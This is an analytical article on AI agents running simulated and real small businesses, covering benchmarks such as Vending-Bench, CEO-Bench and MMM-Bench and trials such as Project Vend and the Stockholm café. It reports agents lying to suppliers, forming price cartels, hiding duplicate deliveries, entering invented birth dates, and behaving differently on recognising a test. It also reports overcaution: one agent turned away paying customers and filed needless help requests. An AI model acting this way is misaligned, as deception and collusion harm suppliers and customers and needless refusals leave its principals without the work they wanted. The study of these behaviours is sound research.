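Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, with $9,628, partly because it recognized that it was in a test. It recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product has a set price sensitivity, reference price and basic level of sales. It treated a supplier's going out of business as a possible set-up and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained poorly, so it paid 40% more than necessary for its goods. On a can that should cost $1 and sells for $2, that cuts the profit from $1 to 60 cents.

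According to 新智元, Andon Labs thinks caution explains only part of the low score, and the agent also had trouble remembering things. But a model may behave differently when it detects that it is in a simulation, so its score is a poor guide to what it would do in a real shop.

### Rivals, cartels and invented prices

In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other, but each gets its own score. When Andon Labs ran four games among three models, each model earned less on average than it had alone.

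| Model | Alone | Against the other two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Far more than three rival agents could open similar online shops, so competition there could cut profits much further.

Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

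Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers. On day 200 of a run without competitors, it had to replace a distributor whose owner had retired. It calculated that it had been paying about 1.2 times a benchmark price and decided to aim for 0.95 times, a cut of 21%. It then told a new supplier that the old one had charged roughly those lower prices "for months", though it had bought from that distributor for only about three weeks. The email listed the same cold drinks, crisps and chocolate bars that it had been buying, so the agent changed its supplier and its bargaining position but kept selling the same products.

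In another run, the new supplier matched a price that Opus 5.5 had invented. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate deliveries. Slides from an Andon Labs talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), quote Opus 4.6 reasoning that "every dollar counts" while considering whether to pay a $3.50 refund it had already promised.

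Such behaviour can raise the score because only the final balance counts. A real shop could lose its suppliers or its payment service, or be taken to court and lose, often after the month in which the trick made money. The simulated suppliers may also be too easy to fool, because language models write their replies. Two newer simulations, CEO-Bench and E-Commerce Bench, therefore use fixed rules to decide who buys and at what price.

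### Dishonest clients and poor memories

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain et al., 2026) tests how well agents learn whom to trust. The agent runs a simulated start-up for a year with $200,000 and a fixed staff, and earns money from contracts. About a third of the clients are dishonest. Once the agent accepts one of their contracts, the work grows until the deadline is almost impossible to meet, and missing it costs 35% of the advertised fee. Their contracts advertise attractive fees, and the agent can identify these clients only from its own failures.

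Dishonest clients offer 32% of the contracts. Suppose all contracts advertise the same fee, and an agent accepts them without checking who the client is. If its staff complete every honest contract and fail every dishonest one, the average contract brings in

0.68 − 0.32 × 0.35 = 0.57

of the advertised fee. Wages have to come out of that, and they rise with each completed contract.

The agent can see only its last 20 turns, so it soon loses any lesson it does not write down. How much an agent used its notes was the best predictor of success, but in two thirds of the runs the notes did not mention any clients to avoid. Half the models accepted dishonest contracts more often than they would have by choosing at random, and dishonest clients caused 47% of the bankruptcies.

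Of the 12 models, only Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 consistently finished above the starting $200,000, and all three averaged more than $1 million. Two others made a profit on average, and the remaining seven lost money. The successful agents worked mainly for one or two clients, because a client's trust can cut the work needed for later contracts by up to half. GLM-5 made almost as much as Opus 4.6 ($1.21 million against $1.27 million) and cost an eleventh as much to run. These models date from early 2026 or earlier, so the best current ones might do better.

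Memory was also a weakness in *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which starts an agent with ¥100,000 on a simulated Chinese marketplace. The agent researches which types of store are in demand, opens up to four of them, and can choose from 6,886 products based on real data from the shopping sites Taobao and Tmall. About a quarter of the suppliers turn fraudulent. Fixed rules set every supplier's prices and concessions, and a language model only puts them into words, so an agent cannot talk a supplier into an impossible discount.

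GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most of the 18 models, with an average of ¥1,431,425, or 14 times its starting money. It ranked 16th at avoiding fraud, so its sales must have more than made up for its losses to dishonest suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud but only average in profit. Four models went bankrupt in some of their runs.

Fan and colleagues then looked at 8,647 cases in which an agent bought the same item again from the same honest supplier. Sixteen of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting lower prices as the year went on, although a buyer should learn with practice how low the supplier will go. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, which Alibaba's Qwen team developed along with the benchmark, improved the most.

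The agents could keep up to 20 notes, and the software deleted their oldest messages when the history became too long. The models' weights did not change during the year, so an agent could recall what it had learned about a supplier only from its notes or recent messages. A business agent that edits its own scaffold would depend on the same kind of memory to know which edits had helped.

### Agents against strategies written by people

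An agent can make a profit in an easy market even if it runs the business badly. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares 15 models with human-designed strategies for the same market. Each model runs a simulated export shop that buys from suppliers and sells to other businesses. Products and supplier prices come from real Alibaba.com listings, and the simulation includes tariff changes, shipping problems and competitors that change their prices.

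The models' average final wealth ranged from $20,856 to $188,488. The agent lost money in 51% of runs, and only four models kept their starting capital intact in every run. The best human-designed strategy earned more than twice the best model's average.

That strategy is an ordinary program, with no language model making decisions. It estimates the demand for each product and how much each sales route contributes to profit, and updates these estimates whenever new sales figures arrive. It uses the estimates to set prices, buy advertising, order stock and move money out of products that are doing badly. It uses only information that the agents could also get, but Pan and colleagues had built the market, so they probably understood it better than an agent could on its first day.

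Some of the weaker agents left money unused while their fixed costs added up, and others cut prices so far that they made little on each sale. Some started selling in a market without the necessary approvals and had to pay large fines. The human-designed program did not have to discover such rules because people had already built their understanding of the market into it. It might lose that advantage if the market changed in a way they had not expected.

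GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied its starting money by 14 in E-Commerce Bench and by 19 in Vending-Bench 2, but in CEO-Bench it struggled to end with more than it started with. Profits therefore depend heavily on how generous the simulated market is, and none of these figures can predict what an agent would earn from real customers.

### A start-up that stopped adapting

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a market that keeps changing. An AI agent runs a subscription software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It can change prices, advertise, improve the product, buy market research and negotiate with large customers. It has to infer the preferences of 26 customer groups from sales, cancellations and social media posts.

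A customer subscribes if the product is better than the minimum quality they would accept at that price. Suppose the minimum is 50 points for a $20 subscription, and the product scores 55. If competitors raise the customer's minimum to 60, the customer will leave unless the agent improves the product or offers a plan that suits them better.

The number of new prospective customers each day depends on several factors. In simplified form, the expected number in each group is

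reputation × room left in the market × calendar effect × social media reaction × demand surge × (advertising + referrals).

The effects of reputation and social media reaction multiply, so halving both cuts the number of prospects by three quarters with no change in advertising. The agent may notice that fewer people are signing up, but it has to work out why.

Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished above $1 million, and none of the three made money consistently across its three runs. Many agents went bankrupt. A rule-based program without a language model did better than all of the models, although it was less flexible. People wrote its rules for this particular simulation, so the result doesn't show that fixed rules are generally better in a changing market.

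Opus 4.8's company is a clear example of an agent failing to keep up. At first, the agent explored many options, and at its peak it had more customers than Fable 5 ever did. After building up cash, it became more passive. Competitors kept raising expectations and customers' preferences kept shifting, and partway through the simulation the company had no customers left. Fable 5 kept some customers throughout and was still adjusting its strategy late in the run.

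Opus 4.8 was able to explore the market, since it had found customers early on, but it made the mistake of exploring less once the company had money. A cash reserve can hide this problem because it reflects past sales, while a decline in quality or reputation may take weeks to show up in cancellations. The newer models in the Back Bay Battery simulation similarly invested too little in the newer technology.

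YC-Bench rewards almost the opposite behaviour, since its best agents chose one or two good clients early and stayed with them. An agent in a real market would not know in advance which kind of market it was in, so it would have to keep spending some money on looking for changes, even in months when it found none.

### How much of the business an agent can change

To pass test 2, a program has to change its business model in response to evidence. The simulations differ in how much of the business model the program can change.

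| Simulation | What the agent can sell | Customers | How it can charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | Goods it can order for the machine | Passers-by | A price per item |
| YC-Bench | Work in four fixed fields | A fixed set of clients | Fees set in advance |
| CEO-Bench | One software product of varying quality | 26 groups | Subscriptions, usage limits, discounts and adverts |
| Business Arena | Goods from real supplier listings | Buyers in markets it chooses to enter | Prices and quantity discounts |
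| E-Commerce Bench | 6,886 products in up to four stores | Shoppers on one marketplace | A price per item |

YC-Bench mostly tests how well an agent runs a business model that people have given it. In Vending-Bench 2, the agent chooses the products but not the machine or its location. In CEO-Bench, it could switch from serving consumers to serving large companies, or start earning from adverts as well as subscriptions. In E-Commerce Bench, it decides which types of store to open. Business Arena has the most direct version of test 2, because the agent declares its shop's focus before opening and can later change it at a cost.

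A high final score is not enough to pass the test, because the agent may only have made a good choice at the start. As with an agent's edits to itself, it would be better to compare two copies of the company, one that changes its focus and one that does not, and to repeat this many times.

*MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated e-commerce company run by a team of agents with different roles. Researchers can return to any saved point, try another decision and compare the results. Even a complete archive from a real company can't show what would have happened if the company had chosen differently. The simulation also produces messages and business records for training other agents, because real archives are scarce and expensive. Google, for example, bid $10 million for the internal data of the bankrupt airline Spirit.

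In MiniCorp, the agents adjusted their decisions to market feedback. They also kept experimenting with advertising despite poor early results, a kind of patience that Opus 4.8 lacked. But they had explicit instructions to think about the long term, so their persistence may have come more from those instructions than from their own judgement.

The evidence supports a limited pass on test 2. Some agents change their prices, suppliers and strategy when simulated conditions change, and Fable 5 kept doing so for most of 500 days. However, the agents chose from options that people provided, and most of the models handled these changes badly. The reported scores do not show that any agent recognised its business model was failing, replaced it and earned more as a result.

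Test 3 requires more, because the program has to earn money in a line of business nobody chose for it. A simulation has to calculate how many people will buy each product, so someone must first decide who the customers are and what they want. In CEO-Bench, market research reveals new groups of customers, but all 26 groups exist from the start. With the same random settings, the agent always discovers them in the same order, whatever else it does. In Business Arena and E-Commerce Bench, an agent can find a product its competitors have overlooked, but only among the products the designers included.

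Vending-Bench 2 is less restricted, since the agent can search the real internet and order products that Andon Labs never thought of. However, as Fan and colleagues point out, a language model generates the demand for each product. If an unusual product sold well, it would be because another model predicted that people would buy it. That model was trained on existing text, so its prediction could be wrong for a product that nobody has tried to sell.

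The agent also has to stay in the vending trade. Apart from email, internet search and payments, the tools Andon Labs listed in its talk are for stocking the machine, setting prices, checking inventory and collecting cash. An agent that discovered demand for home deliveries or repairs could not offer them.

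## Real businesses chosen by people and run by AI

Customers in a simulation can want only what its designers or a language model have allowed for. Since 2025, Andon Labs, Anthropic and the San Francisco start-up Skyfall AI have put agents in charge of real shops, a café and small internet businesses. People chose the line of business in every case, so these trials mainly provide evidence on whether software can change a business model (test 2) and cover all costs without human decisions (test 4).

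### A shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first shop, which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices, decided when to restock and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge for an hourly fee. The customers in this phase were real, but Andon Labs' staff also played the wholesaler without the agent knowing.

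Claudius lost money. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others wanted one too, the agent bought many metal cubes and sold them at a loss. It often quoted a price without looking up the cost. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, it said only that it would keep the request in mind, though six cans cost $15 online. It gave discount codes to people who argued with it, gave some goods away, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

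The agent was also bad at learning from its mistakes. One employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when almost all the customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The change was probably too brief to count as self-improvement by Ren and colleagues' definition.

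Claudius changed its business model after an employee suggested taking advance orders for unusual goods. It announced a "Custom Concierge" service, which was sensible because advance orders reduce the risk of unsold stock. To pass test 2 unaided, a program would have to find such an idea in its own sales records. The metal cubes were a step towards a new market, but a customer proposed them too, and Anthropic had told the agent it was free to stock more than snacks.

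Anthropic blamed many of the mistakes on poor tools and instructions, and on training that makes Claude too eager to please. It expected both to improve. One reason it gave for running the shop was that an AI able to improve itself and earn money without human help "would be a striking new actor in economic and political life".

### How the shop started making money

By December 2025 the business had machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and losing weeks had become rare. A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes how Anthropic had meanwhile replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and how people had made a series of changes to the scaffold.

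| What people added | What happened |
|---|---|
| Records that always show what each item cost | Less risk of selling at a loss |
| Links for taking payment in advance | Less risk that a customer fails to pay for a special order |
| A required check of price and delivery time before each quote | Higher prices and longer waits, but realistic ones |
| A second agent as chief executive | 80% fewer discounts and half as many giveaways, but three times as many refunds and twice as much store credit |
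| A third agent for custom clothing and gifts | A decent profit on many of its products |

Anthropic made these changes over several months without testing them one at a time, so nobody can say how much the newer models contributed and how much the better tools did. Customers were also getting tired of pressing the agent for discounts, which would have helped the accounts even if the agent had stayed the same. Some of the tungsten cubes became profitable after Andon Labs bought a laser engraver and could put logos on them itself.

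The most informative failure is the chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, which Anthropic hoped would impose discipline. It approved about eight requests for generous treatment of customers for every one it refused, and it allowed more refunds. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same model, so they tended to make the same mistakes. A company without people could not rely on another copy of its own model to catch its errors. The required price check worked better because it made the agent look at outside information.

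Project Vend does not pass test 4, even with a profit, because it relied on human help that an independent shop would have to pay for. Claudius had no means of paying suppliers, so a person checked each purchase. People also had to step in when the agents made mistakes. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans it. Claudius offered an employee work as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, it mistook the vote for an election to the job and announced that an employee called Mihir had won, so the organisers had to take back control.

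### Agents that wanted to expand

Results at other offices were no better in the summer of 2025. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* covers seven vending machines run by agents at AI companies and similar firms, using six different models. Together the machines had sold more than $14,000 of goods to over 500 people, but none had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in. The seven appear to include Anthropic's machines, since one business had the same arrangement of shop agents under a chief executive. The report is therefore only partly independent evidence.

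One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, announced a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1. It accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck and sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. It calculated that filling the happy-hour orders would cost $493,345, against revenue of $40. The agent then asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled orders. Another time, people who had copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody received a laptop, because a person had to confirm every purchase.

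Many customers in these offices worked in AI and tried to trick the agents several times a day, which made the agents look worse than they would have in an ordinary shop. But some customers also reminded the agents to make a profit, which strangers would be less likely to do.

Andon Labs found that the agents often tried to expand into new markets. When a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, one agent immediately predicted more than $500 a month "with zero risk". Another customer pretended to have a million dollars to spend on new language-processing algorithms. The agent wrote an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introducing itself as a firm setting up an "algorithm sourcing service" and asking about licences. Human reviewers stopped the email. The agents were eager to enter new lines of business, as test 3 requires, but lacked the judgement to reject bad ideas.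 Both ideas also came from customers, not from the agents.

### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop to the public in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of San Francisco. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the AI agent in charge, Luna, received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Blooloop's *Andon Market* reports that Andon Labs signed the lease and then told Luna to do whatever it wanted with the space.

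Luna therefore had more freedom than Claudius. People had decided that it would run a shop and where, but Luna chose the kind of shop. It settled on what the Andon Market website calls a "lifestyle boutique", selling art prints, books, games, candles, stationery and food. This falls between tests 2 and 3, because Luna could choose its trade within retail, but only one that fits in a room on a shopping street. The choice was very conventional, as Felin and Holweg would expect from a model trained on existing text, though a conventional shop can still make money.

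The agent, Luna, posted job advertisements, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers, who greet customers and restock the shelves. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). The guarantee protects the workers from Luna's mistakes. It also means that Luna did not have to persuade anyone to depend on a software manager for a living, which an algorithmic entity hiring for itself would have to do.

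Early mistakes included muddled work schedules and large orders of things the shop did not need, including the candles reported in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna predicted a profit within three months, but Andon Labs' founders told KTVU that this was unlikely. The reports come from the shop's first weeks, when the costs of the lease and opening stock would strain any new shop's finances.

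Publicity also makes the sales hard to interpret. The shop's website lists coverage by The New York Times, USA Today and NBC News, and some visitors come because an AI is in charge. Few boutiques get free advertising like that, and the next AI-run shop will get less.

### A café with fewer than ten purchases a day

Andon Labs opened its café in Stockholm in the same month. The agent, Mona, started on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with a budget of about $21,000. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona read the lease and listed the tasks ahead, including registering as a food business and paying a $13,000 deposit by a deadline. It hired two baristas, whom it manages over Slack. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) adds that Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened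 accounts with wholesalers.

Mona was much worse at ordering supplies. It bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and the baristas told it the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits. The staff put its strangest purchases on a shelf that customers can see and named it the "Hall of Shame" (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). On some days Mona bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

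Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought the cause was Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Once an old order no longer fits in the window, the agent forgets placing it. Agents in the simulated companies had the same memory problem. A list of past orders, checked before each new one, would prevent some of these mistakes. An agent that can edit its own scaffold could write such a tool in minutes, but it would first have to detect that it keeps forgetting orders.

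Mona was better at finding new ways to charge. A customer who wanted to give away coffee paid $952 for 300 one-cup codes, or about $3.17 each. A start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The naming deal changed the business model slightly, because the café was now selling advertising as well as food. If both payments are part of the $4,000 the café took in its first 14 days, they made up almost a third of that total. We can't infer much about ordinary trade from either payment, because the codes brought in cash before the café had made the coffee, and a pastry name is probably worth more in a café that newspapers write about.

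The café's sales fell from around $290 a day in the first two weeks to about $110 a day over the following six or seven weeks. In about two months it took in roughly $9,000 and paid its suppliers about $15,000, not counting wages and rent. Some of that spending was on setup, which Andon Labs hoped explained the losses.

Andon Labs also upgraded Mona from Gemini 3.1 Pro to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but this did not make the café profitable. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported in November that the café gets fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, the fees for running the model equal or exceed the café's takings. In the Vending-Bench 2 simulation, running GPT-6 Astra cost only about 5% of what its machine earned. The agent has to handle suppliers, schedules and messages however few people come in, so its cost per customer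 rises when trade is slow.

### Would a human manager have done better?

Andon Labs did not open a similar café with a human manager, so there is nothing to compare Mona's results with. A human manager would not have ordered the eggs, but might still have failed in the same location.

In a rough calculation, most of the café's loss comes from costs other than the model's fees. Suppose each purchase brings in $8 and uses $2 of ingredients, and one barista costs $200 a day. Ten purchases a day leave $60 after ingredients, so the café loses $140 a day before rent and the model's fees. If the model costs $80 a day, the loss is $220. Even with a free model, the café would need 34 purchases a day to pay the barista. Perfect ordering would not be enough either, because it would save only the money now spent on waste. The café mainly needs more customers or a different business.

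Under these assumptions, Mona is cheaper than a full-time manager. But in many small cafés the owner also makes the coffee, so management adds very little to the wage bill. Mona cannot make coffee, so it has to save or earn enough to cover its own fees on top of the barista's pay. An autonomous agent would make more sense in a business where it can do the work as well as manage it, such as selling software.

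With only one shop and one café to study, the location could affect the results more than all the agents' decisions combined. To separate the manager's effect from the location's, Andon Labs could open several similar cafés and choose at random which ones get an AI manager. A cheaper test would be to have a person and an agent take turns running the same café for a few months each, though the results would then depend partly on the season.

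The café also shows how a business can fail test 2 while its manager stays busy. Mona arranged naming rights and prepaid coffee. But Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a menu that in June was still typical of a neighbourhood café, with avocado toast, ham and cheese sandwiches and buns. An agent that responded strongly to its sales figures would have to consider cutting its opening hours, catering for offices or giving up the café.

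### Steve-001, which edits itself and runs software businesses

Skyfall AI avoids having to find its first customers by buying businesses that already have some. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Skyfall planned to spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail company and double that company's revenue in six months. NextView, an investor in Skyfall, said people would sign legal papers, set up the first systems and file the taxes, while the AI would handle pricing, growth and operations. On November 9 Skyfall introduced Steve-001, a network of agents that now runs three small digital businesses.

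Of all the systems in these trials, Steve comes closest to software that rewrites itself while it trades. Skyfall AI describes the following loop:

1. Steve keeps a model of the business, written as code, that relates customers, product use, revenue and costs.
2. It simulates possible actions and proposes one, with a forecast, a time frame and a level of confidence.
3. A rule system checks the proposal. Depending on the owner's settings, the action goes ahead, goes ahead with a notice to the owner, waits for approval or stops.
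4. Steve compares the result with the forecast and uses the difference to correct its model and its plan.
5. It can also edit its own code, instructions, tests and division of labour, within the owner's rules.

Practising on a model of the business helps only if the model represents customers accurately, and a small business makes few sales that could be used to correct it. Skyfall had already found that such planning is hard. In Mini Amusement Parks, a theme-park simulation it published in 2025, human players did several times better than the leading language-model agents, according to *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026).

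Skyfall gives two examples of Steve changing itself. Steve tried different versions of its emails to customers, compared the results and rewrote its instructions to match the ones that worked best. During a website update, its growth agent and its engineering agent kept passing the same job back and forth, and one of them lacked the access to do it. Steve then changed its rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes. Both changes came from Steve's own activity and last beyond the job that prompted them, so they meet Ren and colleagues' definition of self-improvement. Neither affects what the business sells or how it charges.

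To pass test 1, the edits must also improve results on later work. Skyfall could check this by still sending the old emails to a random group of customers. Without such a group, it couldn't tell whether a good month was due to the new emails, a price change or chance.

The sales figures have the same weakness. One business's monthly revenue rose by 127.7%, while another's was still 3% below its level when Skyfall bought it. Steve had run both for a little over two months, and the third business had been on the system for only a week.

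Skyfall says this business's revenue grew by 127.7%, or about 2.3-fold, "over the last quarter", which is three months, so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over. If revenue had already risen by 30% by then, it rose by about 75% under Steve. The figure also leaves out costs, and an agent can increase revenue by spending more on advertising than the new customers bring in. A very small business can also double its revenue with a handful of new customers.

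The business that was 3% down should be compared with how it would have done under its previous owner. Its revenue had been falling for five years. If it was losing 20% a year, two more months of decline would have left it nearly 4% lower, almost the same as the actual result. If it was losing half its revenue each year, it would have been 11% lower, and Steve would have prevented most of the fall. Skyfall reports that the business is winning new customers again after a period without any, which suggests some real improvement. A new human owner might have achieved as much, since buyers often change prices, advertising or customer service after taking over a neglected product.

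Steve runs these businesses with a human owner who sets the direction and makes the most important decisions, so this arrangement cannot pass test 4. For instance, an owner could let Steve pay refunds of up to $30 but require approval for larger ones. This is the supervised firm described earlier. If it proves profitable, that will be a reason to keep a person involved.

People also decide which industries Steve enters, because they choose the companies to buy. Skyfall has set aside $2 million to acquire five more start-ups, so Steve may end up running eight businesses without having chosen any of them. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, by contrast, agents have to come up with their own business ideas.

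## Real businesses that AI chose for itself

On December 5, 2026, Andon Labs published results from Make Me a Million-Bench, or MMM-Bench, in which AI agents invented and ran 15 small companies. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five, with $1,000 per company. The agents thought of the products, built the websites, bought the advertising and sold to real customers, but all 15 companies lost money.

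Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the set-up. The companies opened on November 30 and traded for 77 hours, and the rules allowed no human help. Each had a US bank account, a debit card, web hosting, a browser, email and an account with the payment service Stripe. An agent could also start other agents to share the work. The rules limited what it could sell and how:

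- It could not send unsolicited messages to possible customers.
- Refunds had to be easy.
- Products had to reach the customer within 24 hours.
- The customer must not be able to get the same thing by simply asking a chatbot.

The agents therefore had a limited range of businesses to choose from. The 24-hour limit ruled out most goods sent by post and any service that takes a week. The ban on unsolicited messages made the agents depend heavily on advertising, and all 12 sales in the trial came through Google Ads.

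The companies ran on Pion, the platform Andon Labs built for its own vending machines, shop and café. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports that Andon Labs opened Pion to outsiders in September 2026 as a research preview with a waiting list. An owner can hand a Pion agent an existing business or a new idea. Andon Labs wants to learn when AI will be able to gather resources in the real world without help, so it wants to see agents work in far more industries than it could run itself. It worries that an AI with its own aims could spend its earnings pursuing them. It also accepts that large numbers of neglected autonomous businesses would cause more accidents, and argues that strong automatic monitoring must be in place first.

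### What the agents sold

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per company | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

These losses leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish.

One of Fable's companies, Rescheck Desk, sold builders the energy-code reports they need for a permit. The name presumably refers to REScheck, free US government software that checks a house's design against the code, so customers were paying to have someone else do the work. The company made four sales for $316, or $79 each, and lost $134, so it must have spent about $450. Two more sales at the same price, with no extra spending, would have given it a profit of $24 before the cost of the model.

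Same Day Funeral Programs, also Fable's, had the highest revenue of the 15 companies and the largest loss. It sold funeral programmes to two customers for a total of $338 but spent about $841, a loss of $503. It would have needed five customers to break even. The idea is sensible because families often need a programme within a day or two, which suits the 24-hour rule, and they can't easily put off the purchase.

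Fable's other five sales brought in a total of about $44. Four came from Santa Picked Up and one from Translated by Tomorrow. Those two companies spent about $325, or $65 per sale, while the average sale brought in less than $9. The agent needed to charge much more, find customers much more cheaply or drop the product, because better web pages could not have closed a gap that large.

Five of the 15 companies made sales to strangers in a trade that no person had chosen for them. That passes test 3, which requires sales but not profit. These sales are better evidence than those of Andon Labs' shop and café, where some customers came because an AI was in charge. The MMM-Bench companies' customers came through ordinary advertisements, and the companies had closed their books before the results came out.

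But this is a pass only in a limited sense. Translation, permit paperwork and funeral stationery are established trades, as Felin and Holweg would predict. Each company was also new, so the market it entered was its first. The older and stronger claim is that a working company will notice its market shrinking and move into another one, which takes longer than 77 hours to observe.

The trial provides little evidence on test 2 for the same reason. The final sales and losses cannot show whether an agent changed its offer along the way. An agent would also have had little data on which to base a change. Fable's companies received roughly 130 advertising clicks each, and even the most popular had only four customers.

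### How much better the selling would have to be

Fable turned 1.7% of its advertising clicks into purchases. Faisal gives about 4% as typical for businesses run by people. The difference accounts for nearly all of Fable's loss, as a short calculation shows:

1. Fable's five companies took in $698 and lost $1,013, so they spent about $1,711.
2. At a conversion rate of 1.7%, 11 sales mean about 647 clicks.
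3. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales.
4. The average sale was worth $63.45, so 26 sales would have brought in about $1,640, and the five companies together would have lost about $70.

Fable would have broken even at a conversion rate of about 4.2% if prices and advertising had stayed the same and the extra orders had cost nothing to deliver.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the low rate. With 11 sales from 647 clicks, the true rate probably lies between 0.9% and 3%. But the comparison is a little unfair to the agent, since a typical human-run shop is more than three days old and may have reviews, returning customers and a recognised name. A better comparison would give people the same $1,000, rules and 77 hours, and many of them would probably lose money too.

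Andon Labs concluded that leading models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. The calculation supports this conclusion for Fable only if the model is assumed to cost nothing to run. It does not support the conclusion for Neon, which spent about $1,410 on its five companies, nearly as much as Fable, and made one sale, a $128 order at ClearLoad. ClearLoad still lost $265.

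The main difference between these companies and the simulated ones is that these have to attract their own visitors. In Vending-Bench 2, where GPT-6 Astra did so well, people walk past the machine however good the agent is. In MMM-Bench, each of Fable's visitors cost up to $2.64, and GPT-6.2 Astra never found a buyer. An agent can be good at stocking and pricing and still fail to attract visitors, which Vending-Bench 2 doesn't test.

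### The winner that sold nothing

Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, and Astra came first because it lost the least, keeping more than 90% of its starting money. Andon Labs said Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". That calculation was right on these figures, because an agent that left all $5,000 in the bank would have beaten every model in the trial.

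新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports Andon Labs' view that Astra's conclusion owed more to pessimism than to data. Astra's advertising spending supports this view. It spent $65 per company, which at $2.64 a click would have brought its five companies about 123 visitors in all. If those visitors had bought as often as Fable's did, Astra could have expected two sales, with about a one in eight chance of none. For a single company, the chance of no sales was about two in three. Astra could therefore learn very little about whether its products were any good from the lack of sales at all five companies.

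Astra also lost business through caution. It took the 24-hour rule so literally that it turned away people who wanted to pay, including a Santa actor who was available in time. It would not accept websites' terms of service on a company's behalf, and it filed 21 requests for human help, although the trial was supposed to run without any.

Neon needed the least help of the three models in this trial, partly because it lied. It finished tasks that the other two tried to pass to a person, but it twice typed invented birth dates into sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity". Websites and banks ask such questions because they expect a person to be responsible for the account, so an honest agent with no person behind it cannot complete the form.

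Profit over three days is a poor way to rank agents that have to explore, because it favors whichever agent tries least unless another makes a profit. A longer trial would partly correct this, since an idle company can never earn anything, while a company that loses $200 finding a good product might recover it later. But more time would not have made Fable's companies profitable as they stood, because they took in 41 cents for every dollar they spent. Some of that spending may have been one-off, but at anything like that rate, more trading would mean larger losses.

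### Earlier trials with fewer rules

Bottleneck Labs, which tests agents by giving them money and a computer, had run two similar trials that summer with fewer limits on how the agents could find customers. Neither produced any revenue from outsiders.

In the first, Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* (July 2026), people had chosen the business. The lab put an agent called Saul in charge of GutCheck, a simple iPhone app with 61 users, and gave it $350 and 24 hours to grow the business as much as possible. Saul found several possible improvements to the app's code but decided its time was better spent looking for customers.

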